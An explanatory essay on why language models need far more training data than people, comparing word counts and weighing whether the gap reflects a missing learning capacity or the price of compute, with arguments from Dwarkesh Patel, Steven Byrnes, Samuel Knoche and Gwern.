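# Why AI needs more data than people: missing capacity or the price of compute

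## What data efficiency is and how large the gap looks

Data efficiency, often called sample efficiency, is a measure of how little data a person, animal or machine needs to reach a given level of performance. AI systems that write, translate and program learn these skills from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and researchers disagree about why. Some think current methods lack an ability that people have. Others think that developers used so much data because it was cheap, and that they could have managed with much less by spending more on computation.

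### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model processes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The model's loss is its average error on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

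Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. Developers give the model tasks, let it make many attempts at each, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the number of attempts at hundreds to thousands per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The method works only if the model already has some chance of getting the right answer, so developers also pay human experts to write examples in each field.

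A trained model can learn a task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Compute efficiency is different from data efficiency. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, counted in FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. For a small model with 124 million parameters and a collection of 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, one pass over the collection takes about 10^17 FLOP and ten passes take about 10^18. If the nine extra passes improve the model, it has learned more from the same data by using ten times as much compute.

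A data-efficient technique can make a model cheaper, provided that the extra work it does per word doesn't outweigh the work it saves by using fewer words. People often expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve together. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), for example, attributes the high cost of current models to the trillions of words they are trained on, and suggests that data-efficient techniques could reduce it.

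### The counts

The most often quoted figure for how many words a person gets is 100 million. It comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023 to train language models on roughly as much text as a child gets. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), day-long recordings of children's surroundings suggest 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years that makes 24 to 84 million, which the organisers rounded up. A smaller track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

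Other estimates differ a good deal. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) took a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child, which gives 60 million words by age 5 and about 200 million by age 20. Steady reading could take a literate 20-year-old to 400 million. His lower bound, for children who hear little speech, is 6 million words by age 5 and 30 million by age 20. Dwarkesh assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* assumes a higher rate, 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day, and gets 42 million words between the ages of 1 and 5. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the same recordings as the BabyLM organisers but gets 100 million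 to a billion words by age 13.

For models, Frank's article gave 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, a trillion for DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, and a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion for one industry model. Meta has since trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba has trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion. Many companies do not publish the figure for their strongest models, and Dwarkesh's "10s to 100s of trillions" is a guess at it. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, March 2026) compares 10 to 100 million words for a child in early development with 1 to 10 trillion words for a model.

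The table pairs some of these figures, with tokens converted at three quarters of a word where necessary.

| Source of the human count | Person | Model | Ratio, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Literate 20-year-old, upper bound: 400 million words | GPT-3: 500 billion tokens | 900 |
| Feng and colleagues | Child, high count: 100 million words | 1 trillion words | 10,000 |
| Dwarkesh | Adult: 200 million tokens | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
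| Warstadt and colleagues | Child of 12: 100 million words | Llama 3.1: 15 trillion tokens | 110,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | Child, low count: 10 million words | 10 trillion words | 1,000,000 |
| Dwarkesh | Adult: 200 million tokens | 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 |

So for recent models the ratio is between 10^4 and 10^6. Dwarkesh describes it as close to a millionfold, which is the top of his own range, starting at 50,000.

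In 2023 Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, and on 2026 figures it is four to six. The ratio grew because developers added training text. Doubling the text doubles the ratio, even if the learning method stays the same. This is a weakness in the headline comparison, because the size of a training set reflects how much data a developer chose to use, and the developer may have had no reason to find out how little would have been enough. A better measure of data efficiency would be how much data each learner needs to reach the same level of performance.

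### What the ratio depends on

Anyone who computes such a ratio has to decide what counts as data, when the counting starts, and what performance the learner must match.

Even for speech, what counts as data is unclear. The BabyLM organisers include everything said within a child's hearing, whether or not anyone was talking to the child. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* cites an estimate that infants get anywhere from a few hours to several thousand hours of speech a year, depending on what one thinks contributes to learning. That is a spread of up to a thousandfold before any machine enters the comparison. (Counting what children see and touch would raise the human total much further.)

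Repetition is another difficulty. BabyLM limits the size of the training text but lets entrants train on it as many times as they like. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* objects that this is nothing like a child's input. BabyLM's organisers reply that people also replay some of what they have experienced.

In an experiment by Mayer Martins and colleagues, the amount of data saved depends almost entirely on how the words are counted. They pretrained a small model on a 90-million-word collection, then had it write stories, which a second model graded for readability, coherence and creativity. Reinforcement learning on these grades, with one million words of input, helped as much as 410 million more words of pretraining. But those 410 million words were further passes over the same 90 million, so under BabyLM's rule they were not new data.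 The one million also leaves out the 331,200 stories that the small model generated for practice and the data used to train the grader, a version of Llama 3.1. The experiment still suggests that a model can learn something faster from feedback on whole stories than from more next-word prediction.

The same goes for reinforcement learning in large models. Dwarkesh counts a model's own attempts at a task as synthetic data, which widens the gap. One could just as well count them as compute, since the developer produces them by running the model.

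The size of the gap also depends on when one starts counting data. The count leaves out the learner's prior, which is whatever it knows or assumes beforehand. A person who meets a new task already has what evolution and childhood supplied, and a pretrained model has already learned from trillions of tokens of text. Counting only the data used after that point can make the gap look much smaller. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern holds that neural networks learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as people do when the comparison is narrow and like for like, and counts in-context learning among the examples. Dwarkesh thinks a large gap remains even from this later start. He argues that an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while a pretrained model still needs something like them.

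The size of the gap may depend most on which performance has to be matched. In the first BabyLM competition, the winning entries were trained on at most 100 million words, yet they beat Llama 2, which was trained on trillions, on the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding. Measured by those tests, there is hardly a gap left. But *The Limitations of Large Language Models* reports that even the most impressive entries could not handle the kind of basic questions that children ask and understand by age 2.

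Feng and colleagues found a similar split in one experiment. They trained small models on transcripts of videos that children in 20 English-speaking families recorded from their own point of view. When the training text grew from 142,000 tokens, the average for one family, to the full 2.8 million, a standard small model's score rose from 55% to 67% on a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. Its score on a test of everyday world knowledge stayed at 50%, which is chance. The full collection is only about as much speech as a child in a quiet home hears in a year, so the world-knowledge score may not stay flat at 100 million words. Still, quoting a single ratio for both grammar and world knowledge would make little sense.

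The comparison is also mismatched in the other direction. Gwern doubts that any living person could come near a language model's score on a quiz as broad as the ones researchers give to models. Some of those trillions of tokens therefore go toward knowledge that no person has, yet a comparison with a 12-year-old's conversation counts them as part of the gap.

### Two readings of the gap

Frank's 2023 article is an early statement of the puzzle, and in it he offers three explanations that could all be true. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and agents, or brain wiring that lets them acquire it quickly. Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. And much of the language they hear comes from conversations they take part in, often with adults who simplify their speech. Frank added that some of the apparent gap could come from testing, since researchers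 give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He expected a gap to remain even with fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having heard or read only a tiny fraction of the amount of text models are trained on.

He also remarked that data efficiency had not been a priority in a field that had embraced scale. Albert Gu, an AI researcher, similarly writes in *More learning, less data* that everyone knew about the gap and ignored it because scaling worked so well.

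There are two possible explanations for any gap that remains once the comparison is fair. The missing-capacity explanation is that current methods lack an ability people have, perhaps the one behind original discovery. Dwarkesh leans this way and concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". According to the compute-cost explanation, using less data would require more compute than developers have chosen to use.

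The compute-cost explanation has several versions, though, and people can easily defend a weak one and then draw conclusions that only a strong one supports.

- **In principle:** some possible algorithm, with unlimited compute, would learn as much as a person does from as little data. This is hard to deny. If brains are physical systems that a computer can simulate, then a sufficiently detailed simulation of a growing child would do it. But someone who believes in a missing capacity can agree, and add that nobody has the algorithm.
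- **Known methods:** the techniques that developers already have, such as larger networks, repeated passes and synthetic text, would close most of the gap if someone supplied enough compute. Here the two readings really do conflict, and experiments can bear on the answer.
- **Affordable:** those same techniques would close most of the gap at a price that a developer could pay. This is the claim that matters for anyone trying to forecast what AI companies will do, and it could fail even if the known-methods claim is true. If matching a child took ten thousand times the compute of the largest training run so far, price would explain the gap perfectly well, and the gap would stay open for a long time.

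The history that Frank and Gu describe is compatible with all three. Neglect explains why few people tried to save data, but not what they would have achieved if they had tried.

The answer could also be a new algorithm that uses more compute, which fits neither reading neatly. Samuel Knoche, who argues on the forum LessWrong that most of the gap disappears on close examination, grants that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially on how to train a good world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action. He expects these ideas to need more compute of some form. Gwern proposes training networks far larger than today's on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, with very large adjustments at each step. The networks would be expensive, but they would train for relatively few steps, and Gwern hopes to save compute as well as data.

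If something like this worked, both camps could cite it as support. One would point out that the old methods had lacked an ingredient, and the other that the ingredient was fairly ordinary and the real obstacle had been the compute needed to use it. Dividing the credit would require giving the old algorithm the same compute as the new one and measuring how much of the improvement remained.

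## The case that the gap shows a missing capacity

On the missing-capacity view, current models learn poorly, and developers make up for it by supplying data for nearly everything they want a model to do. Someone can hold this view and still accept that extra compute saves some data. Dwarkesh bases his argument for it on how AI companies have improved their models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, bases his on what people can learn, and his argument doesn't depend on counting words.

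### Dwarkesh's argument

Dwarkesh doubts that data efficiency has improved much in the last few years. He thinks companies have mainly given their models more and better data, and used compute to produce it. He includes reinforcement learning in this, because the developer uses compute to find correct attempts and then trains the model to predict them, much as it earlier learned to predict web text.

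Companies also buy data from human experts, and Dwarkesh stresses how specific the data has to be. He points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit the experts. Some listings are for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and others are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who supply finished examples, grading criteria and explanations of their reasoning. He also estimates that the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

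Dwarkesh also thinks open models, whose parameters anyone can download, catch up with closed ones quickly because data drives progress. By the figure he cites, they trail the best closed models by about four months. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't copy training tricks or small changes to the network's design that way. If the tricks mattered most, he says, catching up would be harder.

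Larger models need less data, but Dwarkesh calculates from a published scaling law (a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data) that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. Since people learn from at least thousands of times less data than models do, he concludes that they are on a different scaling curve, which current models could not reach just by getting larger.

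Most of this evidence is about where progress came from, and it could all be true even if no capacity were missing. A company that found data cheap would have bought it whatever its methods could do. Only the calculation about model size bears on what existing methods could do with less data, and making the model bigger is just one way to use compute.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge holds a similar view, based on his experience in the field. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he finds few truly algorithmic improvements that had a massive impact in the past three years or so. The main one is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which depends on good datasets. Millidge argues more directly than Dwarkesh that the effort developers put into training data shows a missing capacity. If developers must still design high-quality examples and practice tasks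 with such care, he writes, their systems "still lack the critical core of learning".

### How much of the progress came from data

Dwarkesh also published a direct test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, he and his collaborators took a publicly documented recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered far larger scrapes of the internet with much more sophisticated methods. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions and calculated how much each improvement reduced the compute needed to reach the same score. Better data reduced it 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

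These figures give rough support to Dwarkesh's claim that data efficiency has hardly moved. In compute-optimal training, where the developer balances model size and data to get the lowest loss for the compute, parameters and tokens each grow roughly with the square root of compute. A 3.7-fold reduction in compute therefore means about 1.9 times fewer tokens. By this estimate, six years of published improvements to models only about halved the text a model needs, although the researchers behind those improvements had little reason to reduce the amount of text.

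The 12-fold and 3.7-fold savings partly overlap, so they don't cleanly divide the credit between better data and better models. If the savings simply multiplied, the 2025 recipe with the 2025 text would need 44 times less compute than the 2019 pair. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Better models would therefore also have saved much of the compute that better data saved.

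The models were also tiny. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP. By the 6 × N × D rule, the biggest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, used more than three million times as much. The experimenters expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also think the main contribution of model research may have been to make very large training runs possible.

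MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives some support to that last point. The group found that most of the innovations it tested bring small savings, less than tenfold in total, and that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that save more as compute grows. Experiments on small models would largely miss those gains. Epoch AI nonetheless suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, though it warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold.

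Some critics think progress can't be cleanly divided between better data and better methods. A commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that practice problems with checkable answers were useless for training until someone invented the reinforcement learning that uses them, so it's hard to say which contributed more. Another forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists gains from method, including a twofold efficiency gain from Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting parameters. It also finds a more than tenfold efficiency gain on one benchmark among models trained without synthetic data, though those models may have had better-filtered web text.

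### Does fast catching-up point to data?

Dwarkesh's inference from open models is weaker than his experiment, because the inference assumes that methods are hard to copy, and often they aren't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals built similar models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

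*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring cycle in which one leading company makes an advance and the others work out what it did. The paper compares open and closed models in three periods, using benchmarks from each. Open models took 8.5 months to close the gap that o1 opened in September 2024. In the current period of AI agents, open models took 4.8 months to match the period's first leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI finds a similar lag between countries, as Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023.

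Companies also train on their rivals' outputs, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this can reduce the compute needed several-fold, and reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But a strong model's outputs reflect everything that went into it, including the training methods and the compute, so the ease of copying it isn't evidence that data made it strong.

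Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that distillation and borrowed methods together make up for having a tenth of the compute. It suspects that Chinese companies have stayed about the same distance behind the frontier because the difference in compute has also stayed about the same.

The real lag may also be longer than benchmarks suggest. Kimi K3, an open model, outscores Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. One reason they give is that developers can raise a score by building practice tasks that mimic a public benchmark. This fits better than the four-month figure with Dwarkesh's picture of skills acquired one at a time.

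### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered and which language models lack. His evidence is the human brain. He thinks that the cortex, its folded outer layer, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. He says that even someone who rejects this has to accept that the design of the whole brain fits in a small genome. People with brains of that design went on to invent farming, science and computers, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.

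Byrnes also points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot just by trying it, improving rapidly within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. He expects a future AI to do the same, without a human or AI engineer adapting it to each job.

The brain is proof that some algorithm can learn this way, but not that the algorithm is very different from the ones researchers already have or that it would need little compute to run. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works, and that theories of it have so far produced only unimpressive toy models.

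Byrnes makes a more specific argument about driving. He claims that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. If one could, he argues, somebody would surely have done it, since it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. Knoche had read him as comparing a teenager's few dozen hours of practice with the billions of miles behind self-driving cars. Byrnes agreed that this comparison was unfair, because the teenager also has years of life experience, but replied that his own claim gives the machine that experience too.

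Objections about mismatched word counts don't apply to this version of the argument. It also contradicts the claim that known methods would close most of the gap with enough compute. Byrnes anticipated the replies that such training would cost too much and that the resulting model would be too big for a car's computer, and he rejected both.

But Byrnes gave no experiment in support, and relied on the fact that no company has built a car this way. He rejects a similar inference from critics who say that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. He answers that wheels on suitcases came late too, and that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The two cases differ because finding an unknown method takes insight, while applying a known one takes only money and effort. But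 on the compute-cost reading, money is what is lacking. If learning from 18 years of video and virtual worlds costs more than any car company would pay, the absence of such a car is poor evidence about the algorithm.

Knoche answered Byrnes's challenge with a bet, giving about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. That is much more than 30 hours, so the challenge would still be unmet even if Knoche won.

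### Skill, intelligence and generalisation

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the tasks. This definition suits this side of the debate because, under it, a system that gains a skill through more training data becomes more skilful but no more intelligent.

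A definition can't show that a capacity is missing. Anyone who applies Chollet's definition also has to correct for prior knowledge, and the raw ratios of up to a million that people quote don't include that correction.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to found Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. Generalising means doing well on cases unlike those in training. It is closely related to data efficiency, because a learner that gets more out of each example needs fewer examples.

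CTech's report on the interview describes Sutskever's example of a coding assistant that agrees it has made a mistake and then brings back an earlier bug, so the user can go back and forth between the two bugs. Sutskever offered two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, and companies may design their training with the tests in mind. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at little else. Both explanations are about how companies train models, which they could presumably change without a new theory of learning. However, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do.

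### Money behind a new method

Investors have backed several companies that hope to find a better way for AI to learn. The purest example is Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. It is considering new loss functions (the measures of error that training tries to reduce) and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters. According to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*, the announcement came on 28 January 2026, the company is valued at $1.5 billion, and its specific research directions are still secret.

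Flapping Airplanes' estimate covers the upper part of the range found by dividing the number of words a model learns from by the number a person does. If the company reached its estimate that way, the same doubts apply. Sequoia's investment in the company is also weak evidence. Its *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* explains the decision partly by how valuable success would be and partly by the quality of the team. If success would be valuable enough, a fund can sensibly back a project that will probably fail.

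The Decoder also reports that Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. Tworek says he left OpenAI because such fundamental research was no longer a priority there. A hundredfold reduction would be remarkable, but it would only bring Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens down to 150 billion, still more than a thousand times what a 12-year-old has heard.

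### Different forecasts from one premise

Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, another critic of current methods, agree that nobody has the algorithm that lets people learn so fast. Byrnes finds this frightening. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once someone finds it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of what people do, will need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to train from scratch and to run. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022, and thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence could take 0 to 30 person-years of further research.

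The hardware forecast doesn't follow from the data gap. An algorithm could learn from very little data and still need enormous compute. Byrnes, who has said that data efficiency is not his main reason for the low figure, relies mostly on estimates of how much computing the brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming GPU. If he is wrong about the brain, the algorithm could still exist but need more compute than he forecasts.

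Bouchard reaches the reassuring conclusion that the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 is well under 1 in 1,000. Bouchard argues that data efficiency has improved far too slowly over the past decade to close the gap in the next one, and that more data can't make up for this in every field. For instance, recordings of psychotherapy sessions hardly exist, and business negotiations happen in private. Bouchard also sees no particular reason to expect someone to discover the missing knowledge soon.

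Byrnes has said that he finds the two positions compatible, and on dates they nearly are. In 2025 he guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, and most of that range falls after 2032. He and Bouchard disagree about how suddenly it could arrive. Not knowing an algorithm is weak evidence about when someone will find it, so the premise they share is not enough to justify Bouchard's extreme confidence.

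Dwarkesh thinks companies can make a lot of money without closing the gap, because they pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. But he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI complements their work. He also counts software engineering among the jobs that regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. For such jobs, he says, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a better way to learn. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do this.

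## The case that the gap reflects the price of compute

In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026), Knoche argues that Byrnes and Bouchard start from a false premise. He thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and from developers training fairly small models on enormous amounts of text. He expects familiar kinds of technique, including larger models, synthetic data, replay of old experience and world models, to close most of what remains. These mostly use more compute for each piece of data, so he expects an AI that learned as efficiently as a person to need more compute than today's models, both to train and to run.

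### Why nobody paid to save data

Developers have historically gathered most of their training text from the web "for virtually no cost", according to Kandpal and Raffel's *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025). They estimated what the training text of 64 language models would have cost if developers had paid people to write it. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. At the same wage and writing speed, the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 would have cost about $24 billion. Kandpal and Raffel want developers to pay writers, but their estimate also shows how strong the incentive to use less text would have been if developers had needed to pay for it.

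While text was free, developers had little to gain from reusing it. A second pass over old text takes as much compute as a first pass over new text, and the model usually learns at least as much from the new text. Knoche notes that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, yet developers have usually found it more economical to add text.

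Smaller models need less compute for each token they generate, which gave developers another reason to prefer them. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), counting the cost of running the finished model favours smaller models and more training tokens than compute-optimal training would use. Larger models learn more from each token, so developers were choosing the less data-efficient option because it was cheaper overall.

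The price of compute relative to text has started to change. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that compute budgets are growing faster than the supply of good text. In small experiments, they found that earlier recipes for training on limited text could produce a worse model when given more compute. They fixed this by adjusting the training settings to the size of the model and by combining several models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports matching the performance of a standard recipe with about a fifth of the text. It seems that developers could have made some of these savings earlier if they had had a reason to look for them.

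The economic argument is weaker for data that companies buy from experts, because this data is expensive and companies would gain a lot from needing less of it. They already use extra compute here, in reinforcement learning, but Dwarkesh says they still hire hundreds of experts for each skill. Either replacing those experts with compute would cost even more or current methods can't do it, and the amount companies spend doesn't show which.

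### The brain as a large model with little data

Animals face a different trade-off between data and size. An animal's experience is limited by its lifespan, but it can grow a larger brain if it can find enough food to run one. Knoche uses an estimate of about 150 trillion synapses for a human brain, while other writers use 100 trillion. Counting each synapse as one parameter, he calculates that the brain is about 15 times the size of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters.

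The difference is far greater relative to the data. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. A 12-year-old who has heard 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, has roughly 750,000 synapses per token, even on the lower estimate. Knoche calls this a terrible way to use a fixed compute budget but a sensible one for a learner with limited experience.

It also leaves the brain a lot of time to process each word. Nobody knows how much useful computing a synapse does, but suppose it is ten operations a second. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would then do 10^15 operations a second. At Dwarkesh's rate of 2,000 words an hour, it would do nearly 2 × 10^15 operations between one word and the next, though much of that would have nothing to do with language. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3 × 10^12 operations per word, several hundred times fewer.

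Over the 200 million seconds that Knoche estimates a child is awake before age 12, however, the brain would do about 2 × 10^23 operations in total. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.6 × 10^25, or 180 times as many. On this assumption the child uses far less data and also less compute, which Gwern considers increasingly plausible. If a synapse did 10,000 operations a second instead, the child would have used more compute than Llama 3.1. The brain is therefore good evidence that a data-efficient learner can do a lot of computing per experience, but not that it must use more compute in total.

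Gwern gives reasons to think that size matters more than a special design. The human brain increasingly looks like a scaled-up primate brain, and researchers have found no major mutation that explains human intelligence. Researchers have also proposed many learning rules that brain cells could plausibly follow, and none clearly beats backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters. Knoche adds that these rules are designed for cells that are noisy and communicate mostly with their neighbours, and computer chips don't have those limitations. Still, nobody knows which rule the brain uses, so the fact that no proposed rule clearly beats backpropagation is only weak evidence about the brain's actual rule.

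Some of Gwern's other observations are evidence against the size explanation. Apes, whales and elephants have large brains but long childhoods, though one might expect them to grow up quickly if larger networks learn faster from each example. Chimpanzees have less than a third of a human's brain and can still be surprisingly clever. People can lose a large part of the brain early in childhood and still develop remarkably well.

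### Is a synapse like a parameter?

Knoche's comparison counts one synapse as one parameter, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. He cites Beniaguev and colleagues (2021), who found that it took an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron in the cortex. This suggests that a biological neuron does much more than an artificial one, and that the synapse count understates the brain's size in parameters. But much of what the network had to imitate may be biological detail that contributes nothing to thinking. Knoche borrows Byrnes's analogy of a transistor, which physicists describe with 22 parameters although a computer uses it only as an on/off switch. Beniaguev and colleagues also didn't test how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network.

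A commenter on *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that the figure should be lower because the brain leaves many synapses in a more or less random state and can't coordinate its learning across the whole network. Someone replied that language models start from random parameters too, and asked why the brain should be worse at training its connections. Gwern finds it plausible that GPT-3 knows about a thousandth of what a person does. If each synapse were worth thousands of parameters, as many people take results in neuroscience to imply, GPT-3 would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's size, so the brain would be using its capacity very wastefully. Byrnes goes further and estimates that the brain holds at most 100 billion bits of learned information. If he is right, the brain stores about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and today's largest models can already hold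 more than the brain does.

Byrnes thinks the picture of the brain as an enormous language model is wrong, though he concedes that it "hangs together" and would explain both why brains need less data and why nobody has built AGI yet. He rejects it partly because brains differ from language models in so many other ways. Brains keep learning throughout life and plan with an internal model of the world. They don't learn by direct imitation the way a language model does in pretraining, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

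These differences are a good reply to the claim that only size separates AI from people, but they don't show which difference lets people learn from less data. Knoche, too, lists continual learning and planning among the missing pieces, and he thinks developers could add them without a wholly new approach. The disagreement is about how much invention that would take.

Byrnes also objects to treating repeated passes over old data as a fair way to match a person. Someone who replays a memory is probably not paying attention to anything else, so he thinks the replay takes the place of new experience. He considers these tricks useful to an engineer with little data and plenty of compute, but somewhat irrelevant to comparing AI with people. His objection matters more for explaining how brains work than for the claim that extra compute could close the gap, since a machine doesn't have to learn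 the way a person does.

### An ideal learner with unlimited compute

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, is an extreme theoretical example of exchanging compute for data. An ideal learner considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

Suppose a program K bits long generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A learner gives each program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, using a programming language in which the weights add up to at most 1. It keeps the programs that reproduce the sequence so far and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight failed to predict the right digit, and the learner discards them. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^−m. The program that generates the sequence is never discarded,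 so its weight of 2^−K always remains, and m can't be greater than K. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

No real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever produce its next digit. Even a cut-down version that tried every 100-bit program would have to run more than 10^30 of them. A commenter who brought up the idea on Knoche's post had the impression that all serious approximations also take a great deal of compute.

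This proves the compute explanation in principle, since a learner with unlimited compute can get by with very little data when a short program explains what it has to learn. It doesn't prove much about complicated subjects. If a language and general knowledge of the world took a program of a billion bits, the guarantee would allow a billion mistakes, more than the number of words a child hears.

The result shows only that one very data-efficient procedure needs an impossible amount of compute. It doesn't show that current methods can trade compute for data. Developers train neural networks by adjusting parameters a little at a time, which is very different from searching through all possible programs, and no theorem shows that larger networks or more passes over the data would bring this training close to Solomonoff's ideal. The result also doesn't rule out the kind of learner Byrnes expects,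 which would need little data and little compute.

### Gwern's catapult

Gwern also sees the brain as an oversized network trained on little data, but doubts that ordinary training would work, because with the usual settings such a network would memorise its small dataset. His proposal depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters.

Gwern starts from a phenomenon called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on an arithmetic problem until it had memorised every example, but it still failed on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes began to solve those too. Gwern thinks the network first settles on memorised answers and shortcuts, and has to be knocked out of that solution before it can find a general rule. He proposes doing this deliberately, by repeatedly raising the learning rate to "catapult" the network out of its current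 solution and then lowering it so that the network can settle into a better one.

The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and would train on about 100 million words. Developers would filter the text heavily and make each batch as varied as possible, to discourage memorising. Gwern expects such a network to remember few facts and to do badly on ordinary tests until late in training, so a developer could easily mistake a working run for a failure. He compares this to people, who forget most of their childhood.

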